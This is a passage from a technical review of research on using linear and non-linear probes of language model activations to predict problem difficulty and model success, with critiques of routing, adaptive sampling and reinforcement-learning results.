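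The two AIME failures also account for the apparent success of non-linear probes. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried small neural networks with one hidden layer of 256 units, which averaged 0.76 at high effort, compared with 0.64 for the linear probes. The researchers suggest that reasoning may move the signal into a form that a weighted sum can't detect. But the networks did worse than the linear probes on both MATH and GSM8K, and the whole gain comes from AIME, where they ordered 48 of the 56 pairs correctly. On E2H-AMC, the reported scores for the two kinds of probe are identical to three decimals at all three effort levels, which may be a copying error. When the target was the success rate instead of the majority vote, the networks' scores fell more than the linear probes' did at high effort.

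The evidence for a drop on E2H-AMC is much stronger. With 2,975 test problems, the standard error is only about 0.01, so the drop from 0.79 to 0.69 isn't chance. MATH shows no drop, even though the model's accuracy rose there too, so more reasoning weakens the probe only on some problem sets.

### Did the activations change, or the failures?

Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that extended reasoning obscures the difficulty signal, but the probe reads the activations before the model starts reasoning. At that point, the three effort levels differ only in an instruction in the prompt. The probe for human difficulty scores about the same at low effort (0.84) as at high effort (0.83), while the set of problems the model goes on to fail changes a great deal.

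The text baselines are a useful check because the problem's words are the same at every effort level. Between low and high effort, ρ with the model's own success fell by 31% for the probe, 40% for TF-IDF and 37% for length. Higher effort cannot have obscured the signal in the words, so either the failures must have become harder to predict or the labels must have become worse at ranking them. The AUROC results show the same pattern, with TF-IDF holding steady on MATH and falling on E2H-AMC, though the probe fell somewhat more than TF-IDF on E2H-AMC.

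Ties could produce most of the fall in ρ. The model's majority vote was right on 60% of the AMC problems at low effort and 84% at high. If 45% of problems scored five out of five at low effort and 80% did at high effort, with the rest spread evenly over the other five scores, the formula for tied groups gives a maximum ρ of 0.95 at low effort and 0.70 at high. For a probe that was equally good in both cases, ρ would then fall from 0.58 to about 0.43, close to the measured 0.40. The 45% and 80% are guesses, but the real shares would be easy to calculate from the raw results.

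A change in the kind of failure might explain the fall in AUROC on E2H-AMC, which ties can't explain. At high effort, GPT-OSS-20B solved 96% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 84% of E2H-AMC, which includes many much easier problems. At low effort, it solved about the same share of each (62% and 60%). Some of the remaining E2H-AMC failures may come from hard HMMT problems, but others may have little to do with mathematics. AIME answers are whole numbers, which software can grade easily, while other contests allow fractions and expressions. E2H-AMC also removes the answer options, which some AMC questions may rely on. If these non-mathematical failures make up a growing share of the total, a probe for difficulty should get worse at predicting failure.

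*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) offers another explanation, that information about the problem fades from the activations as the model writes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B attempted 128 MATH problems 256 times each. A probe on the hidden states after four tokens of output predicted success with an AUROC of 0.849, but the AUROC fell to 0.586 after 16 tokens and stayed near 0.55 from 32 tokens on. The fading looks real, but it can't explain the results for GPT-OSS-20B, because the researchers read all of those activations before the first token of output.

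### How private is a model's own difficulty?

Lugoloobi and colleagues say their probes read a model-specific notion of difficulty. The labels are specific to the model, but the information the probes read is specific to it only if another model's activations would predict those labels less well.

Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tested this with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. To predict which questions Qwen would answer correctly, for example, they trained one probe on Qwen's activations and another on Gemma's, both with Qwen's results as labels. On mathematics, probes on another model's activations did as well as probes on the model's own. Even probes on an embedding model, which turns text into vectors and doesn't answer questions, did as well.

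This might only show that the models tend to fail on the same questions. Both were right or both were wrong on about 75% of the mathematics questions, so a probe on Gemma's activations could do well on Qwen by predicting whether Gemma would succeed. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On those questions, a probe that correctly predicted Gemma's result would always be wrong about Qwen's.

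On factual questions, the model's own activations now had a small advantage, typically about 0.02 in AUROC when averaged over layers, which grew from the early layers to the later ones. This fits the small amount of self-knowledge that Kadavath and colleagues found on trivia in 2022. The test may overstate the advantage somewhat, because it penalises the other probe for any reliance on the wrong model's chances of answering correctly.

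In mathematics, no advantage appeared even under these favourable conditions. On MATH, which had 2,500 to 3,000 disagreements per pair of models, the difference stayed close to zero at every depth. On GSM1K, a newer set of grade-school problems, the other models' activations often did better, but each pair had only about 140 to 220 disagreements. A later check with Qwen3-32B gave similar results.

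*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a related result for larger models. Instead of probing, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict success on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, from the question alone. Each model predicted its own success about as well as the other model predicted it.

So a mathematics probe trained on a model's own failures probably uses features of the problem that many models represent, and learns from the labels which of those features go with failure for this model. For example, Qwen might be weak at counting problems and Gemma at geometry, and either model's activations would show which kind a problem is. This is enough to predict the model's failures better than students' results do, even if the model has no internal estimate of its chances.

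A probe on the prompt gives every attempt at a problem the same score, so it can predict a model's own failures only as a failure rate for each problem. Bulut's probe still couldn't separate successful attempts from failed ones after four tokens of output. On the 22 problems with enough of both to compare, its AUROC within a problem was 0.496. Across problems its AUROC was 0.849, while predicting each attempt from the success rate of the other 255 attempts at the same problem gave 0.981. The problem's success rate therefore contained nearly everything predictable about those outcomes, and the probe recovered only part of that information.

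## Predicting success before answering, and using the prediction

Even a rough prediction of failure is useful if it is available before the model starts answering. A service that runs several models could send each problem to the cheapest one likely to solve it, or make extra attempts only where a single attempt is risky. Researchers usually train probes for these purposes on whether the model answered correctly rather than on difficulty scores. The savings depend on whether the probe still works on unfamiliar problems and on how well a simpler method would have done.

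### From trivia to word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested how well a difference-in-means vector learned on one subject works on others. Their six models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Ministral 8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each model answered about 60,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, always taking the most probable next token. The researchers used 10,000 of these questions to choose a layer and the rest to fit and test the vector. They then used the vector, without refitting it, to score questions from other datasets.

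They compared the direction with the model's stated confidence, from 0 to 100%, and with a text baseline, a logistic regression trained on the same trivia outcomes using question embeddings from an OpenAI model. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the six models.

| Test questions | Trivia direction | Text baseline | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
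| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| GSM8K | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On trivia, the text baseline did better than the direction for five of the six models, but on the three other factual sets, the direction did better in 17 of 18 comparisons. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a signal of the model's own competence, while the text baseline relies on cues specific to trivia.

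That is plausible, but the direction may partly track how famous the subject of a question is. Among the birth years Mistral got right, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. Most models will have learned these dates, so a direction for fame would predict success on factual questions without measuring what this particular model knows. In the experiments by Ashuach and colleagues, a model's own activations had an advantage of only about 0.02 over another model's, which fits this explanation.

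The failure on GSM8K can't be due to arithmetic as such, since the direction works well on questions like "What is 5 plus 2?" Nor can it be due to a shortage of data, since training on about 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as training on the full set. The models did surprisingly badly on GSM8K, solving between 11% and 44%. Qwen2.5 7B solved 36%, whereas the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 69% in tests by Lugoloobi and colleagues. The models in the trivia study probably gave short answers without writing out the steps. If so, the failure may not carry over to models that reason first.

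The activations do contain some information about success on GSM8K, but along directions other than the trivia one. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted a direction to GSM8K, it classified 65 to 67% of questions correctly, compared with 50% for the trivia direction. Right and wrong answers seem to have equal weight in these figures, since always predicting failure would otherwise have scored at least 56%. The directions from the smaller datasets were mostly at right angles to one another, so each may largely reflect cues associated with success on one kind of question.

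Transfer works better within mathematics. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on MATH and tested them on GSM8K. For three Qwen2.5 models, these probes had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.73, not far below the 0.76 to 0.77 of probes trained on GSM8K. Transfer was less reliable for reasoning models. For the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, the MATH probe had an AUROC of 0.515 on GSM8K, close to chance.

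The choice of label seems to matter less than the choice of training problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that greedy success is easier to predict than a majority vote because it involves no sampling noise. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the average AUROC over three datasets was 0.84 for greedy success and 0.76 for the vote. Most of that difference comes from AIME 2025, where the greedy attempt solved two of 30 problems. On MATH, the two scores were 0.837 and 0.838, and for the 7-billion-parameter version, the vote was slightly easier to predict.

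### Will the program pass its tests?

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* uses 444 LiveCodeBench problems and one small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, whose first attempt passed the tests on 178 of them. The probe reads only the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The author trained it on a random 80% of the problems, used only those problems to choose the layer and regularization penalty, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this 50 times with different splits.

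The average AUROC over 50 splits was 0.881, with a stated 95% margin of 0.008. This margin is too narrow for new problems because it only measures how much the average varies with the choice of splits, all of which reuse the same 444 problems. A standard approximation for 178 successes and 266 failures gives a standard error of about 0.018, or a 95% margin of about 0.035.

To control for length, the author fitted a line to predict each of the activation's 2,560 entries from the number of tokens in the prompt, then subtracted the predictions. The probe's AUROC fell to 0.842, still far above the 0.657 for length alone. No non-linear model of length did better than 0.657, so the probe is measuring more than how long the problem is.

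Length is a weak baseline, though, and the only one in the study. Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried TF-IDF, the weighted word list, on LiveCodeBench, where success means that at least one of five programs passes.

| Model | Problems solved | Linear probe | TF-IDF | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 14% | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 15% | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30% | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

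The word list does almost as well as the probe for the two coding models and slightly better for the R1 distillation. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from several contest websites, and a word list may detect a site's house style as well as the topic. It would probably do well on the 444 problems too. If so, much of the 0.842 would have a simpler explanation than an internal estimate of success. The study also stopped every attempt at 1,024 tokens, so some failures may be programs that were cut off before they were complete, and the probe may partly predict how long a solution needs to be.

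### The first 48 tokens of reasoning

A probe can also predict success after the model has started to reason. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, first released in July 2026 and rewritten in November, tests this on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for each token. In synthetic logic problems, the model must decide whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some facts and rules. The probe reads the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test excludes answers that have already stated a conclusion by then. On 412 answers, 45 of them wrong, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in the tokens it wrote.

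Confidence turned out to be too easy a baseline. On a second set of 1,164 questions, the author added six facts about each question, such as the number of rules and the depth of the proof. Confidence and these facts together scored 0.681, and the hidden states scored 0.683. Combining everything gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.006 to 0.109. (One of the six facts was which option is correct, which nobody would know for a new question.)

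Much of the information is also in the visible text. The author fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, to predict success from the prompt and the same 48 tokens. It scored 0.770 on the first set and 0.701 on the second, about level with the probe. This result is somewhat sensitive to how the answers are labelled. When the author relabelled the first set using the first conclusion stated in each answer, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B did worse than the probe on both sets.

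Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question removes difficulty as a factor. On the second set, the probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs, and TF-IDF on the same tokens did so in 75%. Both seem to detect answers that reach a conclusion early. The wrong answer reached its conclusion first in most pairs, and in the other pairs the probe scored the right answer higher only 52% of the time. On GSM8K, the probe scored the right answer higher in 53% of all pairs, which is consistent with guessing, as was the result of Bulut's experiment on MATH.

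In this model, adding the activation at the end of the prompt to the question facts raised the AUROC by only 0.026, with an interval that includes zero. So on the logic task, most of the information the probe detects beyond difficulty appears after the model starts reasoning.

### A value function

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Already Knows*, borrowed a method from reinforcement learning. They treat the hidden state after each token as a position in a game, and learn the value of each position. A finished answer has a value R, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before that, the value of a state s at token t is

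V(s_t) = γ × E[V(s_{t+1})]

where E is the average over the tokens the model might write next, and γ is a discount of at most 1. Suppose γ is 1 and the first token leads with equal probability to a state worth 0.9 or to one worth 0.3. The question is then worth 0.6, which is the model's chance of success.

If γ is below 1, the estimated value depends on both the chance of success and the expected length of the answer. A correct answer of T tokens contributes γ^T, so with γ = 0.99 it contributes 0.37 at 100 tokens and 0.13 at 200.

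A two-layer neural network learns to estimate V from the hidden states of the language model's last layer. Training shrinks the gap between its estimate at one token and γ times its estimate at the next, so every token of every sampled answer helps train it. To predict difficulty, the researchers apply the network to the question alone. They call a question easy if the language model answers it correctly in all three attempts.

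For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that also accepts images, the AUROC was 0.94 on MMBench and 0.93 on ScienceQA, two sets with many image questions. It was 0.81 and 0.73 on two sets of common-sense questions, and only 0.67 on GSM8K. The method did much better than asking the model whether a question is hard, which performed close to chance. None of the five methods in the comparison is a plain probe on the same activations, so the results don't show whether the value function itself helps.

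The network failed when Zhu and colleagues trained it on Qwen2.5-7B and applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, with AUROCs of 0.47 and 0.50. The entries of two models' activations have no common meaning, so a network fitted to one model's activations won't work on the other's, whether or not the models represent difficulty similarly. Ashuach and colleagues avoided the problem by training a new probe on the other model's activations. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) similarly forecast the average activation of Qwen3.5's and Gemma 4's answers from Qwen2.5's activations on the prompt, nearly as well as from those models' own.

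### Choosing a model for each problem

Lugoloobi and colleagues used their probes for routing, which means deciding which model should answer each problem. Every candidate model has its own probe, and the router picks the model with the largest

p − λc

where p is the probe's estimate that the model will succeed, c is the model's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters.

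Suppose a small model costs 0.1 to run and has a 70% chance of solving a problem, and a large model costs 1 and has a 95% chance.

| | Small model | Large model | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.2 | 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68 | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 | large |
| λ = 0.4 | 0.70 − 0.04 = 0.66 | 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55 | small |

The choice switches at λ = (0.95 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.1) = 0.28. On an easier problem, with chances of 93% and 97%, the choice switches at 0.04, so the router picks the small model at both settings.

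The rule compares estimates from different probes, so each probe needs accurate probabilities as well as a good AUROC. If one probe overstated every chance of success by 0.1, its ranking of problems would be unchanged, but the router would send too many problems to that probe's model. Lugoloobi and colleagues therefore use Platt scaling, which converts each probe's score s to a probability p = σ(as + b), with a and b fitted on validation problems.

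The pool consisted of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation, and GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. In every case, the final answer was the majority vote of five answers. These are the results on MATH's 5,000 test problems, with costs based on a commercial provider's prices.

| | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 82.7% | $3.28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | $4.00 |
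| GPT-OSS-20B, medium effort | 91.4% | $11.78 |
| R1 distillation | 91.4% | $18.43 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | $40.00 |
| Router, λ = 0.2 | 91.7% | $10.35 |
| Router, λ = 0.1 | 92.1% | $12.56 |
| Router, λ = 0 | 93.0% | $28.37 |
| Perfect knowledge of outcomes | 95.7% | $6.37 |

At λ = 0.1, the router matches the high-effort model at 69% lower cost, which is the paper's headline saving of about 70%. This figure also accounts for the small cost of having every model read every prompt.

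Most of that saving requires no probe. Running GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort on every problem is 71% cheaper than running it at high effort, and accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points. The router at λ = 0.2 costs 12% less than medium effort and is 0.3 points more accurate. A simpler router in the same paper uses Qwen2.5-Math-7B by default and switches to the medium-effort model when the probe gives less than a 60% chance of success. It matched the medium-effort model's accuracy at 17% lower cost.

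The probes still improve routing on MATH. The router at λ = 0.1 solved 92% of the problems, while randomly assigning the same shares of problems to the five options would have solved about 87%. The remaining gap to perfect knowledge overstates how much better a probe could do, because perfect knowledge includes which model happened to solve a problem by luck.

### Thirty problems and a saturated test

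On AIME 2025, the router matched the high-effort model's 28 correct answers out of 30 for $1.15 instead of $1.75. Lugoloobi and colleagues give the saving as 37%, but it is 34% by these figures. The router sent 16 problems to high effort, 13 to medium and one to the R1 distillation. A random assignment in those proportions would have solved about 26, so the evidence that the probes chose well is a margin of about two problems. The high-effort probe also ranked successes and failures on this test worse than guessing.

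The router also needs a value for λ. It matched the best model at λ = 0.1 on MATH and λ = 0.04 on AIME, but at λ = 0.08 on AIME it solved two fewer problems. Someone using it on new problems would have to choose λ in advance, and might save less or lose some accuracy.

Routing had almost no room to improve on a single model on GSM8K. Qwen2.5-Math-7B alone solved 94.5% of the problems for $0.43, and the router solved the same share for $0.47. The router sent slightly more than half the problems to GPT-OSS-20B, although Lugoloobi and colleagues say it identified Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the best value. Routing should help most when models differ a lot in price and fail on different problems, but on GSM8K the cheapest models were already about as accurate as the expensive ones.

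### Choosing the number of samples

Self-consistency is a majority vote over many sampled answers. It often improves accuracy, but 40 samples cost about 40 times as much as one. Yoon and colleagues use a difficulty probe to decide how many to take. Their probe learns from MATH's levels rather than from the model's own failures, and estimates the probability that a problem is hard:

1. Compute the average of this probability over the whole dataset.
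2. If a problem is below the average, take one answer and stop.
3. Otherwise, sample five answers. If the most common one makes up at least half of them, return it.
4. If not, keep sampling until one answer does.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 6.7 samples per problem and got 69.6% right, compared with 66.7% with 40 samples. Gemma 3 4B averaged 5.2 samples and got 70.0% right, compared with 67.6% with 40. The gains are probably due to chance, since the standard error with 500 problems is about 2 points, but there is no sign of a loss. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 8.7 samples and again did no worse, even though the probe had been trained only on mathematics.

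The probe accounts for only part of the reduction in samples. The method also stops as soon as half the answers agree, while Adaptive Consistency, an older method without a probe, waits for 95% agreement and used an average of 11.3 samples on MATH-500. A rough calculation can separate the two effects. If half the problems take one sample, the method's average of 6.7 means the others take about 12. Without the probe, the easy half would take at least five samples each, and usually just five, for an overall average of about 8.7. On these assumptions, the looser stopping rule lowers the average from 11.3 to 8.7, and the probe lowers it further to 6.7. The paper doesn't test the looser rule without the probe, which would check this estimate directly.

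Human difficulty may also be the wrong guide to where extra samples help. If every wrong attempt at a problem gives the same answer, a majority vote over five samples raises a success rate of 0.6 to 0.68 but lowers a rate of 0.2 to 0.06. Voting does less harm when the wrong answers vary, because the right answer can then win with fewer votes. Extra samples are most useful on problems of middling difficulty for the model, and a probe that predicts the model's own success rate is better suited to finding them. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved five of the 30 problems with 40 samples each, and still solved five when the method cut the average to 24.7. Many of those samples probably went to problems it had little chance of solving.

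*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports that once four answers to a question were complete, an early probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to trust, beyond what the answers' agreement, length and confidence and the facts about the question already provided. The probe's only advantage was that it was available sooner. The same study used a probe on the prompt to decide which questions should get more passes through the model's layers. On 50 test questions, this did no better than giving the extra passes to questions at random, although more passes did help overall. The model solved 38% of the questions with one pass and 84% with two.

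## How further training changes the difficulty signal

All the probes described so far read models that had finished training. If a model relies on its difficulty signal when it reasons, training that improves its reasoning might also make the signal clearer. Lugoloobi and Russell tested this by fitting new probes to one small model after every training step. Other evidence comes from finished models that share a base model but were trained differently afterward.

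### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the text of its successful attempts more likely. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, has the model write several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, two right answers out of eight give an average of 0.25, so each right answer counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the problem provides no training signal. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) describes such training as shifting probability among reasoning patterns that the model learned earlier. The reward doesn't measure difficulty, so any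 change in a difficulty probe is a side effect.

### A new probe at every step

Lugoloobi and Russell trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 MATH problems of level 3 or higher. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, with ten times its usual learning rate, and saved a checkpoint at each of 67 steps. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43. Because the peak is the best of many scores on the same test, it slightly overstates the model's accuracy, but the standard error is only about 2 points.

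Part of such a gain can come from learning to finish an answer. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) compared ten reinforcement learning checkpoints that started from this same base model. On 146 of 395 problems that the base model rarely solved, more than a quarter of its attempts had no final answer in the required format. Performance tended to improve more on problems with more of these unfinished attempts.

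At each checkpoint, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted new probes to the students' AMC scores and the pooled-model GSM8K scores. The AMC probes stayed about the same or improved, mainly in the middle layers. The GSM8K probes got worse in the early and middle layers, losing up to half of their ρ. Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that reinforcement learning amplifies human difficulty and overwrites model-derived difficulty. "Amplifies" is a strong word for the AMC result, which they also describe as mostly stable. The best AMC probe on the untrained model already had a ρ of 0.824, and no probe on any model they tested exceeded 0.884.

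### What the residual regression can show

Accuracy rose during training, so it would correlate with anything else that rose. To remove the trends, Lugoloobi and Russell fitted straight lines predicting accuracy and the probe's ρ from the step number. They then regressed the accuracy residuals on the ρ residuals, where a residual is how far a checkpoint lies above or below the line. The slope was +6.66 for AMC (p < 0.001) and −0.63 for GSM8K (p = 0.022). If accuracy is measured as a fraction, the AMC slope means that a checkpoint with a ρ 0.01 above its trend tends to have an accuracy 6.7 percentage points above its trend.

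A straight line removes a steady drift but not a shared curve. Accuracy in reinforcement learning often climbs quickly and then levels off, and a probe's score might do the same for unrelated reasons. Here is an invented run with five checkpoints, with residuals in brackets:

| Step | Accuracy | AMC ρ | GSM8K ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 (−0.02) | 0.820 (−0.003) | 0.450 (+0.030) |
| 1 | 0.70 (+0.01) | 0.829 (+0.0015) | 0.360 (−0.015) |
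| 2 | 0.74 (+0.02) | 0.835 (+0.003) | 0.300 (−0.030) |
| 3 | 0.76 (+0.01) | 0.838 (+0.0015) | 0.270 (−0.015) |
| 4 | 0.76 (−0.02) | 0.838 (−0.003) | 0.270 (+0.030) |

The slopes are +6.67 for AMC and −0.67 for GSM8K, almost the published values, even though the three columns share only a pattern of changing fast at first and slowly later. The AMC slope is ten times steeper only because the AMC probe moves so little. The real curves may look different, but the regression can't rule out that the published slopes also come from this shared pattern. Correlating the changes from one checkpoint to the next would be a stricter test.

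The p-values are also too small, because their calculation assumes the checkpoints are independent. The model at step 31 is the model at step 30 plus one update. If neighbouring residuals correlate at 0.9 in both series (a guess), 67 checkpoints carry about as much information as 67 × (1 − 0.81)/(1 + 0.81) = 7 independent ones. With 67 points, a p of 0.022 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.28. With seven, the correlation would have to be about 0.75 to reach the usual significance threshold.

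### One run, and labels that stand still

These results all come from a single training run. Lugoloobi and Russell say that memory limits kept them from tracking more than one random seed. They also trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, but the appendix shows only its training curve and no probe results, so that run can't serve as a replication. The ten checkpoints that Duan compared would be a better sample because eight groups released them. Fitting AMC probes to each would show whether the runs that gained most in accuracy also have the clearest signal.

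The size of the GSM8K drop is surprising. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment comparing four models trained by reinforcement learning alone with their base models, one of which was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The average cosine similarity between the activations of each trained model and its base was at least 0.9998, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. A probe could hardly lose half of its ρ if the activations changed that little. However, the prompts were for testing safety behaviour, so activations on mathematics may have changed more. The tenfold learning rate in Lugoloobi and Russell's run may also have changed their model more than usual.

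Even a solid drop in probe performance on GSM8K would not show that a model's *own* difficulty becomes harder to read. The AMC and GSM8K labels cover different problems and come from different sources, and the GSM8K labels describe other models. The GSM8K labels also stay fixed while the model changes. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracked 1,495 GSM8K problems during GRPO. The average success rate rose from 0.66 to 0.80, and the rate for half of the problems changed by at least 0.125, though some of that change is sampling noise. A probe could perfectly track the model's changing chance of solving each problem and still get worse at predicting the old leaderboard results.

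To settle this, researchers would need to measure the model's success rate on the AMC problems at each checkpoint, then fit one probe to those rates and another to the students' scores. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. In the closest work, Lugoloobi and colleagues compared reasoning efforts in GPT-OSS-20B and found that the human-difficulty probe held steady while the own-success probe weakened, but the model's weights were the same throughout.

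### Finished models from the same base

Lugoloobi and Russell's scores for 60 finished models allow a different check. For five base models (Qwen2.5-Math at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5 at 14 and 32 billion, and Llama-3.1-8B), they probed the base model, its instruction-tuned version and the version that DeepSeek distilled from R1 by training on R1's written solutions. These are the averages of the best probes' ρ:

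| Labels | Base | Instruction-tuned | R1 distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2H-AMC | 0.844 | 0.847 | 0.849 |
| GSM8K | 0.474 | 0.504 | 0.491 |
| Codeforces | 0.590 | 0.661 | 0.686 |

Neither kind of training makes a noticeable difference on the AMC problems, and the GSM8K scores don't fall. The training of Qwen2.5-Math's instruction-tuned versions included GRPO, and their GSM8K scores rose from 0.454 to 0.464 at 1.5 billion parameters and from 0.399 to 0.506 at 7 billion. These figures use the best layer for each model, so they could miss a drop confined to earlier layers. But they make it unlikely that GRPO generally destroys information about difficulty.

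Codeforces is the exception. Its scores rise clearly after either kind of training, though much of the rise may again come from familiarity with the chat template. Distillation does not consistently beat ordinary instruction tuning: it scores higher for three of the five base models, ties on one and scores lower for Llama (0.718 against 0.757). *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in OLMo-2-7B, using a probe for information given earlier in the prompt. The probe's accuracy rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with the first round of fine-tuning on example responses, then levelled off during preference training and reinforcement learning.

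### Coding models

Lugoloobi and Russell report that specialised training slightly helps difficulty probes on Codeforces at 7 billion parameters and mostly hurts them at 32 billion. At 7 billion, probes on OpenHands (a model for software agents) and Qwen2.5-Coder both scored 0.04 higher than probes on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 of the same size. At 32 billion, they scored 0.05 and 0.06 lower, respectively. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that more specialised training may disrupt what larger models have learned about difficulty.

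The scores at other sizes point to a duller explanation:

| ρ on Codeforces | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.612 | 0.612 | 0.629 | 0.616 | 0.720 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct | 0.656 | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.665 | 0.656 |

The coding models score about the same at every size. The general model scores unusually high at 32 billion parameters, even above the 72-billion version (0.698). The coding model's apparent loss at that size is mostly due to this high baseline.

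The agent developers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, not the baseline model. Compared with Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, OpenHands scores 0.001 higher at 7 billion parameters and 0.013 higher at 32 billion. SWE-agent-LM, another model for software agents, scores 0.001 higher at 32 billion but 0.08 lower at 7 billion. With 500 problems, the standard error of a single score is about 0.026, so only the 0.08 drop looks like more than noise.

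### The four reversed heads

Distillation appears to have a larger effect, since attention heads 10 to 13 respond to difficulty in opposite ways in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Lee and colleagues conclude that training redistributes the difficulty signal within the model without eliminating it.

Distillation may have caused the reversal, but this isn't a before-and-after comparison. The DeepSeek model started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, not Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the reversal could come from the mathematical pretraining or the instruction tuning instead. It could also come from the probes. Each model has its own probe, and a head's score depends on that probe's direction. Two directions can rank problems equally well but give the same head opposite signs. Fitting two probes to the same model, each on a separate half of the data, would show whether the signs are stable enough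 for a reversal between models to be meaningful.

Lee and colleagues also suggest that distillation compresses the variation related to difficulty, because the distilled model's probe transfers worse to MATH500. But on DeepMath, where they trained the probes, the distilled model's probe does at least as well as the other model's.

### Better reasoning without a clearer signal

Gjølbye and colleagues made the most direct comparison of reasoning models with ordinary ones. They paired six reasoning models with instruction-tuned models of the same family and size. Four of the reasoning models are R1 distillations, and the others are QwQ-32B and Phi-4-Reasoning. For every model, they fitted ridge probes at each layer to the last token of the prompt, with their pooled-model difficulty as the label. They then compared the models' best R² (the share of variation in difficulty that the probe explains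 on new problems).

In programming, the differences within pairs were close to zero, some positive and some negative. This is a strong test because the reasoning models are much better at these problems. Their ability in the Rasch model is 2.3 to 3.9 higher, so if an ordinary model solves a problem 10% of the time, its partner solves it 52% to 85% of the time. The probes also showed no consistent advantage for reasoning models in mathematics or logic. The mathematics comparison is less useful because four of the six reasoning models had slightly lower estimated ability than their partners.

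During generation, probes predicted difficulty less accurately from the reasoning models' activations in programming and logic. In logic, their best R² was between 0.16 and 0.33, compared with 0.36 to 0.50 for the ordinary models. But Gjølbye and colleagues first removed everything that solution length could predict. If a reasoning model's solution length tracks difficulty more closely, this correction removes more of its difficulty signal.

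Better reasoning doesn't reliably come with a clearer difficulty signal before the model answers. The GRPO run is the only evidence that the two improve together, and it is weak.

One likely reason is that training mostly improves what happens after the model has read the problem. In *Reasoning as State Transition*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared seven models from the Qwen2.5-7B family, including R1 distillations and one trained by reinforcement learning alone. They used a probe to predict the right answer, rather than the difficulty, before the model wrote anything. On true/false and multiple-choice versions of MATH problems, the largest improvement over the base model was 11 to 12 percentage points for the probe and 49 to 54 points for the written answers. On logic puzzles, the probe improved by at most 5 points, while the written answers improved by 13 to 33.

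## Predicting and changing how long a model reasons

Reasoning models write more before answering hard problems than before answering easy ones. This length might be determined during the reasoning, or the activations might largely determine it before the first word. Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models*, argue that models plan it in advance. They studied QwQ-32B and the R1 distillations of Qwen models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and later added a Llama distillation.

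### Reading the length from the prompt

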